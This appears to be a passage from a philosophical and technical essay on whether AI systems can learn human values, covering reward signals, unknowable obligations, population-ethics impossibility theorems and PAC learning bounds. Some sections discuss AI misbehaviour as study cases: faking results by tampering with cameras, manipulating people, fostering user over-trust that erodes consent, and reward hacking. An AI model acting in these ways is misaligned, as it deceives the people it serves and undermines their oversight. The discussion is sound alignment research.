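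Facts about the world don't seem to be evidence of what an agent values, since she could pursue almost any goal whatever the world is like. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the brain's reward signals, such as pleasure and disgust, provide this evidence. In their account, the brain uses rewards, along with everything else it knows, to update its beliefs about values, which are distinct from the rewards themselves.

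They illustrate this with escamoles, a Mexican dish. A diner tries it, enjoys the taste and concludes it is good. Then someone tells him he is eating ant larvae. He feels disgusted and lowers his estimate. Someone else tells him escamoles are very healthy, and he raises it again without any new feeling, because he already values health. Finally, he reflects that he would feel disgust at any insect in his mouth, whatever his values were, and partly discounts that reaction.

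Statisticians call the final step explaining away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he initially thinks his values are equally likely to count against eating larvae or not. He expects to feel disgust 90 per cent of the time if they do and 10 per cent if they don't. When he feels it, the probability that his values count against eating larvae rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90 per cent. Then he remembers his automatic aversion to insects and revises the two figures to 95 and 80 per cent. The probability falls to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 per cent, so he now learns very little about his values from the disgust.

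In a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell ask what these beliefs are about. They imagine a television showing a computer-generated object that exists nowhere else. Viewers can still notice a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later, because the pictures are consistent with a single object. In the same way, they say, a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent valuation gives a compact description of her reward signals. They accept that whether any such valuation fits is an empirical question, and that if none does, she has no underlying values.

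This gives Wentworth and Lorell a way to tell a change in values from a change in beliefs about values. Pregnancy and ageing can change values, because they can alter someone's reward signals for years, and two valuations, one for before and one for after, then describe those signals better than one. But a man who thinks he wants power may find that he is squeamish about trampling on other people to get it, and realise that he always would have been. His values stayed the same, but he had misjudged them. Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush as neither kind of change. They compare it to half the screen turning blue, which viewers would take as a fault in the television and not as a change in the object being shown.

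The drug example is ambiguous, because some people who take a drug say that it is wonderful and that they want more. One commenter on the follow-up points out that both descriptions are possible, and that people differ over whether they regard the urge as their own. Another gives the example of rats that find salt unpleasant until they are short of it. The rats' values may have changed, or they may have wanted a steady level of salt all along. The reply in the discussion is to choose the more compact description, but Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a preference for simple explanations would not separate people's wants from their mistakes. Reward signals are richer evidence than behaviour, but the shortest description of them might be a wiring diagram of the brain that doesn't include values.

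One reader questioned the claim that *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* by describing a sadist who feels good when he hurts people, disapproves of this, and avoids doing it. The reader suggested that hurting people might still be one of the sadist's values, outweighed by others. Wentworth and Lorell reject that reading. On their account, the sadist can treat his pleasure as the diner treats his disgust, as a signal caused by something other than his values.

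If this account is right, a system that goes by what people say or choose will copy their mistakes about themselves. A system that could observe the reward signals might know a person's values better than she does, but it would still lack any signals she never receives. If she never tastes escamoles, for example, her signals may not show whether she values them. The ambitious learner could test this by having her taste some in a simulation. The account therefore allows for many values that people haven't discovered, but not for values that no possible test could reveal, because something that made no difference to a person's signals in any situation would not be part of the pattern, and so would not be one of her values.

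### Obligations that nobody could know

Moral obligations may not depend on evidence in this way. Sorensen (1995), in *Unknowable Obligations*, imagines someone facing two buttons. One will destroy the city of Greensboro and the other will save it. Doing nothing will also destroy it, and the person cannot find out which button is which. Sorensen says the person ought to push the button that saves the city. If that is an obligation, the person cannot know it.

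Many philosophers would deny that it is an obligation. They accept what Sorensen calls Access, the principle that an act is obligatory only if the agent can know that it is. Sider (1995), in *Sorensen on Unknowable Obligations*, defends this principle by pointing out that someone who pushes the wrong button has a good excuse. He is more confident that an act is blameworthy only if the agent could have known that it would be. Someone who accepts only this second principle can say that pushing the wrong button was wrong but that nobody should be blamed for it.

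Sorensen objects that Access would let people escape their duties by staying ignorant. Suppose an heir suspects that his parents' will tells him to give part of his inheritance to charity. If he burns the only copy unread, he can never know that he has to give anything, so according to Access he doesn't have to. Sider accepts this, but adds that the heir did have a duty to give before he burned the will, and that burning it was wrong. The heir could try to make himself unable to know that he mustn't burn it, but that would be wrong too. Sorensen thinks this leads to an endless series of ever more obscure duties. Sider doubts that anyone could describe a real case even ten steps into the series. Bondar (2022), in *Access and Unknowable Obligations*, argues that the duty not to make one's duties unknowable may, from a certain perspective, be unknowable itself.

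Even if Sorensen is right, his examples don't support step 4, which would need a moral principle that nobody could discover. Like the woman with the plaque, the person at the buttons knows what matters and lacks only a fact about the world, in this case about the wiring. The heir lacks only the text of the will.

Sider notes that anyone who accepts Access will reject moral theories that make duties depend on facts the agent cannot know, such as consequences in the distant future. They will probably prefer a theory on which duties depend on the agent's own motives and beliefs.

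### Caring only about what people can comprehend

In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (2025), the pseudonymous writer Q Home proposes a similar limit on values, which is that people by default care only about variables they could in principle easily optimise or comprehend. Anything too hard for people to grasp could not have become a value, because they could not have pursued or considered it. New values grow out of old ones, so people come to care about something harder only if it resembles something easier. For example, complex ideas of fairness develop from simple ones.

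Something is easy to comprehend, in this sense, if it behaves simply in normal circumstances, like a ball that moves slowly and smoothly, has few parts and doesn't jump from place to place. This takes little understanding, so a caveman who knows how his spear behaves can comprehend the cloud of atoms it consists of without having heard of atoms. Q Home ranks several things connected with diamonds by how easy they are to comprehend. People are most likely to care about how a diamond looks and about the cloud of atoms that they call a diamond, followed by its individual atoms, the photons bouncing off it and, last, quantum entanglements between its atoms and others. A learner could therefore start with the variables that are easiest for people to comprehend and move on to harder ones only when it needed them.

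Q Home compares this to a trick for cheating at video games. To find where a program stores the number of lives, a player loses a life and discards every stored number that didn't fall, then gains a life and discards every number that didn't rise. After a few rounds, only a handful of numbers are left, often including both the actual number of lives and the number displayed on the screen. So the search rules out most of the options, but it can leave both the thing people want and the appearance of it.

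To distinguish real results from faked ones, Q Home relies on the idea that faking a result usually involves variables that are harder to comprehend than those involved in achieving it. A robot can pile up stones by carrying them, but it has to tamper with electronics to make cameras show a pile that isn't there. One commenter doubts that this is reliable, arguing that pink paint seems simple only because an industry already makes it, and that an AI starting from nothing might learn to manipulate people before it could reproduce that industry. Q Home replies that if making the paint is as hard to comprehend as manipulating people, the AI should either not make it or keep the process well away from people.

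The commenter TsviBT thinks the principle is wrong about what people value. In TsviBT's view, friends matter to us partly because we never fully comprehend them and they can always surprise us, and fun also depends on meeting things we don't yet understand. TsviBT calls such values provisional, because they refer to something that nobody is supposed to be able to spell out completely. Q Home answers that people can care about a comprehensible property of an incomprehensible thing. For example, a game may contain a generator of random-looking numbers. Anyone can want the designers to leave the generator as it is, even though hardly anyone could form a preference about its exact state at a given moment. Q Home says that caring about a friend works in much the same way.

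TsviBT replies that this describes only the short-term forms that values take, not the values themselves. The two disagree about how much an AI needs to know. If it only has to avoid killing, brainwashing or disempowering people, "leave my friend as she is" may be enough. An AI that has to help a friendship go well over many years will also need to know which changes in a friend are growth and which are damage, and it can't learn that from the comprehensible property.

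David Manheim raises a different objection, that people don't comprehend their values at all. People have pursued delicious food for millennia without understanding the chemistry of food or the brain. In his view, they taste something, their brains produce a verdict, and they make up reasons afterwards. Q Home concedes that judgements of taste and beauty depend on inscrutable machinery in the brain, but argues that to want good food, people need only know that some foods taste better than others. They would need to understand chemistry to want particular chemicals to cause particular tastes, but not to want the existing connection between food and taste left undisturbed.

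Manheim replies that being able to judge the cases people can reach reveals little about the rest. Suppose a woman rates tea with one, two and three spoonfuls of sugar at 2, 4 and 6. A straight line through those ratings gives ten spoonfuls a score of 20, though she would probably find it undrinkable. A learner can ask her to taste that tea, but it can't have her try every possible future. Q Home says that the proposal is to draw a boundary around the things people might value and tell the AI not to disturb what is inside, and that it was never meant as a way to learn values in detail or extend them to new cases.

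The principle therefore restricts what people can value, but doesn't show how much they value each thing. Knowing that people care about diamonds and not about entanglements doesn't show how many diamonds they would trade for a holiday. A value can also be comprehensible without being detectable by others. The principle counts against one version of step 4, in which people value something too strange for any person to think about, but only for people as they are now. Another commenter wants to improve his own mind to have more articulate preferences. Q Home accepts that the principle may not hold for such people in future, and says that their present values are enough for building a safe AI with limited tasks. Present values would not be enough for ambitious value learning.

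### Questions with no settled answer

Manheim also doubts that people's values are stable or coherent. If they are not, some questions about them may have no answer. In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong compares two uncertain questions. One is whether a teapot is now somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars. It either is or isn't, even if nobody ever finds out. The other is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Maradona scored with his hand and the referee allowed the goal. Everyone already knows the relevant facts, which are that Argentina won according to the referee and FIFA, and broke the rules in doing so. Whether that was a proper victory depends on what one means by victory, and no further investigation could settle it.

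Armstrong says that researchers often assume a person has a true reward function R and present a procedure P for finding it. Unless they can show that R exists, he argues, they have proposed P as a definition of the person's values. If P gives a strange result, researchers who believe in R will try to make P converge on it better, while those who treat P as a definition will ask whether it is a good one. A football authority might similarly ask whether the referee's decision should define victory, since referees can miss a handball. Armstrong thinks it is better to treat P as a definition even if there are objective moral facts, because nobody has yet given a satisfactory definition of R, and it is hard to make a procedure converge on something undefined.

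Trying to learn someone's values can also change them. One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's follow-up imagines a child whose friends all have a puritan work ethic, and who learns to feel good about dutiful work. With different parents, the same child might have learned to love puzzles. The commenter also describes moving to a new community and mysteriously coming to share its political opinions within a few years. A system that talks to someone every day to learn her values is also part of her surroundings, so two systems that ask different questions might end up with different answers, each of which she sincerely endorses.

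Such a value is not unknowable in the way that step 4 requires. Sider makes a related point about another of Sorensen's arguments, which supposes that it is indeterminate whether someone is obliged to vote, perhaps because he made a vague promise. Sorensen argues that the person then can't know that he is obliged, so according to Access he is not obliged, which contradicts the assumption of indeterminacy. Sider replies that if it is indeterminate whether he is obliged, it is also indeterminate whether he can know it. There is no definite fact that he is unable to know. Similarly, a learner's regret has no definite size where there is no truth for it to know.

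### From what people want to what a system ought to do

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that learning values from data faces a deeper problem, which David Hume identified in the eighteenth century. Purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be the case. A record of someone picking answer A over answer B doesn't show whether she was expressing a moral conviction, following a whim or trying to influence what the system does later. Spizzirri concludes that more records can never reveal what she ought to choose.

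Much of this is the planner problem again, and the same answer applies, since designers can include assumptions about which choices reflect what people want. Spizzirri objects that such assumptions are themselves value judgements, which is true but doesn't make them wrong. Whether a woman cares about honesty is a factual question that evidence can bear on, whether or not Wentworth and Lorell are right about the form that evidence takes. No data about her will answer the moral question of whether a system ought to serve what she cares about. It follows from Hume's point that designers have to answer the moral question themselves, but not that the factual one is unanswerable.

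Spizzirri also argues that the concepts people use to express their values can split as AI changes the world. For example, an assistant at first gets a user's consent by asking for explicit approval. Later, she trusts it so much that she approves things she would once have refused. Its training encouraged that trust because trusting users are easier to help, so it is doubtful whether her approval still amounts to free consent. Spizzirri says that a rule written earlier can't flag the problem because the distinction between approval and free consent did not exist when it was written. That seems too strong, since people worried about manipulated consent long before AI. But the user's earlier answers may not determine how much trust is too much, and she may have to decide.

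### Four conditions that no ranking can meet

Results in ethics suggest that people's convictions can be definite but inconsistent with each other. This is a harder problem than undetermined values, which might only be gaps that a learner could fill in arbitrarily. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) presents several such results from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The simplest has four conditions for ranking populations by how good they are.

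- **Quality.** There is some equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Dominance Addition.** Making everyone in a population better off and adding more people with positive welfare does not make things worse.
- **Inequality Aversion.** Take any three welfare levels, high, middling and low, and any group at the high level. There is some larger group at the low level such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to be at the middling level.
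- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.

Each of these sounds reasonable, but an example with invented numbers shows why they conflict. Suppose that a welfare of 100 is very high, that anything from 0 to 3 is very low, and that the population Quality requires is a million people at 100. Inequality Aversion requires only that some number of people at the low level be large enough, so suppose that number is 999 million.

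| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| X | 1 million people at 101 and 999 million at 1 | 1,100 million | 1.1 |
| Y | 1,000 million people at 2 | 2,000 million | 2 |
| Z | 1,000 million people at 3 | 3,000 million | 3 |

Dominance Addition implies that X is at least as good as W, because the original million are better off and the newcomers have positive welfare. Inequality Aversion implies that Y is at least as good as X, and Egalitarian Dominance implies that Z is better than Y, so Z is better than W. But Quality implies that W is at least as good as Z, because a welfare of 3 is very low. These conclusions contradict each other, so no complete ranking meets all four conditions.

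Familiar formulas avoid the contradiction by breaking one of the conditions. A system that maximises total welfare ranks Z above W, which breaks Quality. One that maximises average welfare ranks W above X even though everyone in W would be better off in X, which breaks Dominance Addition. Some philosophers argue that we should accept a conclusion of this sort. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into a powerful system while there is so little agreement about which to accept.

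Learning the ranking from people doesn't help. If supervisors accept all four conditions and compare these worlds two at a time, their answers will form a cycle. A model that gives each world a number has to contradict at least one of those answers, and which one may depend on the order of the questions. This can happen if a system asks for three of the comparisons and infers the fourth. If it doesn't ask about W and Z, it will infer that Z is better than W. If it doesn't ask about Y and Z, it will infer that a billion people at 2 are at least as well off as a billion at 3. The supervisors would reject both inferences, even though each follows from their sincere answers. The procedure has then partly defined the values it was meant to find.

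Eckersley recommends making the target uncertain instead. One way is to use a partial ranking, which can leave two worlds unranked against each other. He proves that at least two of the four comparisons must then be left open. If only W and Z were unranked, the other three comparisons would still put Z above W. One consistent option ranks Z above Y and Y at least level with X, and leaves W, the small, happy world, unranked against all three.

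The other way is to spread probability over complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 1. At least one of these probabilities must therefore be 1/4 or more, or 1/n or more for a circle of n comparisons. A system could reach this limit by giving a probability of 1/4 to each of four rankings that each break a different condition. It would then be 75 per cent confident in each condition, and could not be more confident than that in every one.

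Few systems will ever have to choose between populations of different sizes on this scale, but Eckersley argues that the same tensions are present in smaller decisions, such as how to allocate doctors' time among patients. He also conjectures that there are similar conflicts between welfare, freedom, knowledge and fairness. The theorem applies only to people who accept all four conditions without exception, so it would no longer apply to someone who became less sure of one of them after seeing the table.

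### Learning something other than a complete ranking

Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it must rank one of any two outcomes above the other or treat them as exactly equal. Spizzirri follows Berlin and concludes that no utility function can represent human values completely.

Two options can lack a common measure without being equal. Suppose a woman has to choose between a job abroad and staying near her elderly father, and neither seems better to her. If the two were equal, an extra £100 in salary would make the job better, but £100 makes no difference to her dilemma. No numbers can represent this, because if the job and staying both had a value of 50, the job with the extra £100 would have to be above 50, and so above staying.

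Most alignment research nevertheless tries to measure values on a single scale. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. Of the 94, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation. Smart and colleagues trace this approach to economics and argue that it commits researchers to treating values as individual, static and reducible to one dimension.

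Their evidence supports some parts of that picture better than others. They built the sample from papers that cite four influential works on learning from human preferences and feedback, so it was bound to contain many papers that use preferences. Pairs of readers agreed about 85 per cent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 54 per cent of the time on whether it treated value as one thing or many, and 51 per cent on whether it treated values as static. An engineer can also train a model to output a single number without believing that human value is a single thing. The trained model will still rank every pair of outcomes it scores, including pairs that people can't rank.

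None of this makes values unlearnable. A learner could find out that people accept each of the four conditions, and that the woman doesn't rank the job against staying. It can't learn a complete ranking that agrees with all of these facts, because there isn't one. Step 5 of the sceptical argument is true in these cases only if the right target has to be a complete ranking. If the target may leave some outcomes unranked, a learner can find out which ones.

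Spizzirri replies that this only postpones the difficulty, because a system that acts must eventually pick one option. To do so, it must weight the values, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which is too slow for a system that makes many decisions. But choosing an option doesn't require ranking it above the others. If the woman tosses a coin and goes abroad, she hasn't claimed that going is better or acted against any comparison she does make.

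Repeated arbitrary choices can leave her worse off. Suppose she has accepted the job with the extra £100. She doesn't rank it against staying, so she might switch to staying. She doesn't rank staying against the job without the extra £100 either, so she might then switch to that. She would then have the same job for £100 less, although neither switch went against her preferences. She can prevent this by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up, but then what she should do next depends partly on her earlier arbitrary choices.

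## How much data and computation learning values would take

A learner may fail to find out what someone values even though the evidence exists, because collecting or processing it would take too much time or computation. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) calls this intractability and distinguishes it from indistinguishability, where no amount of data would help. The tea drinker who may be choosing out of habit is a case of indistinguishability. If people's values were merely intractable, step 4 of the sceptical argument would be false as it stands, since the values would be knowable. But a weaker version would be nearly as serious a problem, because some of what people value would still take more time or computation to learn than any real system has.

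### How many examples a learner needs

In 1984, Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard way to measure how much data and computation learning takes. The learner sees random examples with the right answers and picks a rule from a class of candidates, called hypotheses. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its rule is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same source. A class is efficiently learnable if some learner can do this for any ε and δ, using data and computing time that grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ.

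For a finite class H that contains a perfect rule, a short argument gives the number of examples. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time fits m random examples with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

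Suppose a household robot has to learn when it may enter a bedroom, with ε = δ = 0.01. If its designers have narrowed the possibilities to 1,000 rules, it needs (6.9 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 1,150 examples. Suppose instead they know only that some program a million bits long, about as much text as a novella, captures what the family wants. There are 2^1,000,000 such programs, but the natural logarithm of that number is about 693,000, so about 69 million examples are enough. If all its users wanted the same thing, a company with a million users could collect that many examples by asking each user 70 questions.

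The number of examples the bound requires becomes impractically large only when the rules have no short description. If a situation consists of 40 yes-or-no features, there are 2⁴⁰ possible situations, or about 1.1 trillion. A rule that may give any answer in any situation needs a separate entry for each, so there are 2^(2⁴⁰) such rules. The bound then requires about 70 times as many examples as there are situations. Seeing one situation gives the learner no information about any other, so it would have to memorise the answer for each one.

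Even an infinite class of rules can be easy to learn. Suppose someone finds the bedroom too warm above a certain temperature, which could be any number. Learning theorists measure a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. Here it is 1, because no threshold makes the cooler of two temperatures too warm and the warmer one fine. About 460 random nights are enough to learn this threshold with ε = δ = 0.01. A class of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

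These figures assume that the class contains a perfect rule and that nobody mislabels an example. Without those assumptions, the number of examples needed typically grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, which here means at least a hundred times as many. PAC learning limits how often a rule is wrong, but not how serious its mistakes are, so the 1 per cent of nights on which the robot makes a mistake could include the night of a fire.

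Having enough examples doesn't guarantee that a computer can find the rule. Suppose the robot may enter if the door is open and the light is on, or if someone has called it, or if the smoke alarm is ringing and nobody has answered. With 40 features there are at most 3¹²⁰ rules of this form, so about 14,000 examples are enough. But *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) notes that finding a rule of this form is NP-hard. Most computer scientists therefore think no method can be fast in every case.

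The difficulty disappears if the robot may write its rule in another form. Any rule like the family's is equivalent to a list of requirements such as "the door is open, or someone has called, or the alarm is ringing". The robot can start with all 512,000 possible requirements of this kind and cross out each one that failed on an occasion when the robot was allowed in. This takes little computing time, but the new form allows many more rules, so the bound rises to about 35 million examples.

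### Whether values belong to a class that is hard to learn

Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the survey, has suggested that human values may not be efficiently learnable. This is incomplete as stated, because efficient learnability is a property of a class of rules, not of a single rule. If a class contains only one rule, the learner can pick it without any data. The class represents what the designers don't know at the start, so whether the suggestion is right depends on how much they can rule out.

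Showing that human values belong to some hard-to-learn class would not prove that they are hard to learn, because every rule belongs to such a class. Even "Never enter the bedroom" is one of the 2^(2⁴⁰) possible rules over 40 yes-or-no features, a class that is hopeless to learn. To prove that human values are hard to learn, someone would have to describe a class that contains them and that no designer could safely narrow down, then show that this class is hard to learn in the situations people actually face, whatever form the learner's answer takes. The proof would also have to cover learners that can ask questions and read, since real systems don't have to wait for random examples.

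Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists unlearnability among the proven impossibility results, but the proofs it cites concern particular mathematical problems, which somebody would still have to connect to values. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves average cases to future work. He reasons that anyone who could control such a system could also control simpler ones. This is a sensible way to look for a guarantee, but failing to solve the hardest case would not show that the easier ones are unsolvable. Yampolskiy says, for example, that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses.

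Children provide some evidence that a large part of human values can be learned from a feasible amount of data. A ten-year-old has been awake for about 50,000 hours, and in that time has learned a good deal about what the people around them care about. But children probably start with helpful assumptions from evolution, so their success doesn't show that a machine without those assumptions could do the same. It also doesn't show that a machine could learn what people would want in situations nobody has faced.

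### Reaching agreement by exchanging messages

PAC learning treats people as a source of labels. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) instead models people and AI systems as agents who exchange messages until they agree, and calculates how many messages they need. Each task has D possible states of the world and an objective f that scores every state from 0 to 1. Each agent has a prior over the states and some private knowledge that rules some of them out. A message is the sender's current expectation of f. The other agents infer from this number what the sender must know, and update their own expectations.

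Suppose Alice and a robot are deciding whether to serve a guest soup. The score f is 0 if the soup contains nuts and the guest is allergic to them, and 1 otherwise. Alice knows that the guest is allergic, the robot knows that the soup contains nuts, and each gives the other fact a probability of ½. The robot announces its expected score, 0.5. It would have announced 1 if the soup had been free of nuts, so Alice now knows that the soup contains them. She announces 0, which reveals the allergy to the robot, and they agree after two messages.

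This was quick partly because Alice and the robot had the same prior. Nayebi doesn't assume that agents do, so they must first exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with a common prior. Each informative message lets some agent distinguish states that it couldn't distinguish before, which can happen at most D − 1 times per agent. With N agents, it may take about N messages to produce the next such improvement, so this stage takes on the order of N²D messages. Nayebi's upper bound for M tasks adds the cost of reaching agreement from there:

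T = O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)).

The O means that the formula ignores constant factors. ε is the largest difference between two agents' expectations that still counts as agreement, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For one task and two agents, the bound is of order D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states. With ε = δ = 0.1, the second term is 10,000. If a state has 40 yes-or-no features, D is 2⁴⁰, so the total is about a trillion messages. For two agents who start with a common prior, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an earlier bound by Scott Aaronson of order 1/(δε²), which is 1,000 for the same ε and δ.

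These upper bounds show that some procedure will succeed within that many messages, but the agents may need fewer. Only a lower bound could show that agreement takes too much communication to be practical. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, every procedure needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, which doesn't depend on D. For two agents, one task and ε = 0.1, this is about 13 bits, ignoring constants. The gap between the lower and upper bounds is therefore enormous.

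Nayebi closes most of this gap, but only for a restricted set of procedures. Each bit of a message may change how likely the states look by no more than a constant factor. The agents must build their common prior by one particular method, which relies on equations by Hellman and Samet. Their initial knowledge must also link every two states by exactly one chain. Under these conditions, the lower bound for some objectives and priors rises to order

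MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)).

Here ν is a minimum distance between the agents' priors. If ν is 0.5 and D is 2⁴⁰, then Dν is about 550 billion. If the priors differ by only one part in a trillion, Dν is about 1 and D hardly matters. Agents who start with nearly the same beliefs can therefore avoid the large requirement, as may agents who use a different method.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable". The general lower bound supports this only if people have an astronomical number of separate values, because the bound grows in proportion to the number of values. Two agents would need at least about 13 million bits, ignoring constants, to agree on a million separate values, which is less than two megabytes. The minimum becomes enormous if people have a separate and unrelated concern for every possible state. Nayebi mentions this case but doesn't show that human values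 are like it.

Real agents also have limited computing power and must estimate expectations from samples. Nayebi proves that they can still agree, but the proof's bound on the time they need grows exponentially with D. Even with very loose tolerances, and excluding the time needed to find a common prior, the bound for two agents and one task is a number with about 19 trillion digits. This is again an upper bound for one procedure.

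The corresponding lower bound applies when two agents' priors differ by ν and the difference is hidden in a rare state. Agents who rely on sampling may then need at least about 1/ν samples. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its target, is "globally inevitable", and recommends that overseers concentrate on the most dangerous situations. The recommendation is sensible, but the proof shows only that sampling can miss a rare disagreement, not that a system would exploit it. If ν is tiny, the disagreement also hardly changes the average score, so missing it matters only if the average is a poor guide in that rare state, such as a fire.

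### Whether safe systems are too rare to find or too hard to check

Yao goes further than Nayebi and argues that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Engineers use machine learning because they can't write down every rule, Yao says, but teaching a rule takes a comprehensive set of examples, which nobody can produce without already knowing the whole rule. Yao overlooks that people can judge cases without being able to state the rule. The bedroom robot, for example, could choose among 1,000 rules using 1,150 answers from a family that had never stated any of them. Yao is right, though, that a finite number of examples can't generally guarantee an error-free rule.

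One of Yao's mathematical arguments is that the safe settings of a neural network have measure zero, so a randomly chosen setting has no chance of being safe. Yao's proof sketch relies on the claim that a small change to the network's weights can always turn a safe policy into an unsafe one, but this is true only at the edge of the safe region. For example, if a network multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by a single weight w, and only outputs above 1 are catastrophic, then every weight up to 1 is safe. Increasing w slightly from 1 is dangerous, but increasing it slightly from 0.5 is not. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372 per cent) met a safety threshold of 1 per cent. Safe policies were rare there, but there would have been none if the safe set had measure zero.

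A related argument relies on how rare safe policies are, but rarity alone doesn't make a function hard to find, because neither people nor training algorithms choose functions at random. If only one of the 2^(2ᵐ) possible yes-or-no functions of m binary inputs is safe, the safe fraction is tiny. The function that tells whether a number is even is just as rare, and any programmer can write it in one line.

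The argument about checking is stronger. Yao builds a policy from a logical formula, so that the policy is safe exactly where the formula is true. A program that could quickly check the safety of every policy could then quickly tell whether any given formula is always true, and no known method can do that. So checking is hard in general, but designers don't have to check every possible policy and can try to build one that is easy to check. Yao also assumes that the checker already has a definition of harm, so the argument doesn't address whether a system could learn what people consider harmful.

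Yao extends this result to policies with a small permitted error rate, but only when that rate is lower than the smallest error rate a faulty policy could have. With 40 yes-or-no inputs, that smallest rate is one in 1.1 trillion. Larger error rates are much easier to detect. If a policy passes 459 random tests, testers can be 99 per cent confident that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a billion times, the standard Yao expects society to demand, they would need about 4.6 billion tests. A computer might run that many if it could score the results itself, but people couldn't judge them all.

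Yao's best defence is that random tests are misleading for a powerful optimiser, because it searches for unusual cases instead of meeting them by chance. For example, Soares's animatronic figures would rarely appear in a random sample of scenes, but an optimiser could manufacture them. A low average error rate is therefore not enough for such a system. But this doesn't show that correcting the errors would take too much data or computation, because designers can also search for the plans the system rates highest and ask people about them.

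Yao points out that a system needs more than 1/p random samples to learn about a disaster with probability p. For a one-in-a-million disaster, it takes about three million samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A robot may need a lot of data to predict what will start a fire. But the family it works for can tell it that they don't want a fire, so it can learn this without seeing one.

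Yao supports the remaining two main claims only with informal sketches. The first is that real-world safety rules contain more information than any feasible network could store alongside its other abilities, but Yao doesn't estimate how much they contain. A hundred thousand pages of rules would take about 300 megabytes as plain text, and large networks occupy many gigabytes, though not all of that is available for storing rules. The second is that training a system to be more capable generally makes it less safe, because the training smooths over the sharp exceptions that safety depends on. That may happen in some networks, but only experiments could show how often.

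### A learning problem that the axioms leave open

*A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017) describes a learning problem for which mathematicians using ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, can neither prove nor refute that a solution exists.

Imagine a paint shop whose customers ask for exact shades, each a number between 0 and 1 with infinitely many decimal places. After seeing a fixed number of requests, the shop must write a finite list of shades that will cover at least two thirds of future requests. The list has to include shades nobody has asked for yet, because demand might be spread evenly over a million shades.

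If the shades were whole numbers, the shop could simply list every number up to the largest one requested. After 99 requests, the chance that the next is larger than all of them is at most 1 in 100, because each of the 100 requests is equally likely to be the largest. With endless decimals, the shop needs another way to get from a few shades to a longer finite list. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a suitable method exists only if there are finitely many sizes of infinity between that of the whole numbers and that of the decimals. Gödel and Cohen had already shown that ZFC doesn't settle questions of this kind.

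This problem does not arise on a real computer. If it stores each shade in 64 bits, there are only 2⁶⁴ shades, a finite number. Ben-David and colleagues accept that their case may not occur in practice. They wanted to show that the general definition of learnability depends on assumptions about infinite sets, and that no quantity like the VC dimension can characterise what is learnable in general. JS adds in *Learnability*, a post to a logic mailing list, that the model is unrealistic because the learner has to output an infinite amount of information.

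Ben-David and colleagues' result is about what the axioms can prove, not what computers can do. Taylor explains in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* (2019) that researchers use "undecidable" both for statements that the axioms can't prove or refute and for questions that no program can answer in finite time. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) proves that learnability is undecidable in the second sense, because no program can tell for every learning task whether a learner could complete it. It adds that this matters less in practice, because people can usually choose a class of rules that they already know to be learnable.

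Any finite class is learnable if it contains a good enough rule, so these results don't rule out a finite system learning ordinary human judgements. Learning them could still take a very large amount of data. A neural network with a billion 16-bit weights can represent at most 2^16,000,000,000 rules, and the PAC bound for that many rules is about 1.1 trillion examples. In practice, networks of this size learn useful rules from far fewer examples, so a bound based only on the number of rules can greatly overstate how much data a learner needs.

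### How structure reduces the cost

Worst-case bounds cover the hardest target in a class, and human values may be much easier to learn. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, according to which all learning algorithms do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Most possible problems have no pattern, so nothing a learner has seen helps it with new cases. If problems have some structure, a learner that uses it can do better than others.

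The table shows how much this could save when situations have 40 yes-or-no features and the learner has to predict a score for each situation.

| What the learner assumes | Numbers it has to learn |
|---|---|
| The score may be anything in each situation | About 1.1 million million |
| Single features and pairs of features each add a fixed amount | 821 |
| Only single features add a fixed amount | 41 |

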